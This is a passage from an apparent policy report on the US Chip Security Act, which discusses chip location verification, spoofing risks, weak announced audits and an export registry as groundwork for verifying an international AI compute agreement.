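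Universities may have a better opportunity in testing these products. The committee's text would require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence that somebody has disabled or spoofed the mechanism. Companies and regulators would then need to know how an owner might spoof the software and what traces that would leave. Hardware-security laboratories are good at answering both questions, and a successful attack on a legally required system would be easy to publish.

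The Act also directs the Commerce Department to examine further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The department could pay universities to do some of this work, but the reported provisions do not require it to.

Work done for the Act would only partly apply to an AI agreement. An export regulator mainly wants to know where a chip is, while a verifier checking compliance with a training cap also has to know what the chip has computed. A good location check could run on every exported GPU and still not reveal that 10,000 of them had trained a forbidden model at an approved address.

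Inspections under the Act might also be too weak for an agreement. Rehman points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. An owner who had lent out 1,000 of its 10,000 chips could recall them for an announced visit and return them to the borrower the next day. Inspectors would find every chip present, with the right serial number and a valid key. The sampling calculations earlier in this report also depend on the operator not knowing which chips inspectors will open, or when.

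Rehman also points to an optional provision that may be more useful for a treaty than the tracking itself. It would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip exported from the United States. The two sides of an agreement could use that record as a first draft of a registry, but it would leave out chips that never left the United States and chips made in China. Those are the chips each side would have the most reason to ask the other about.
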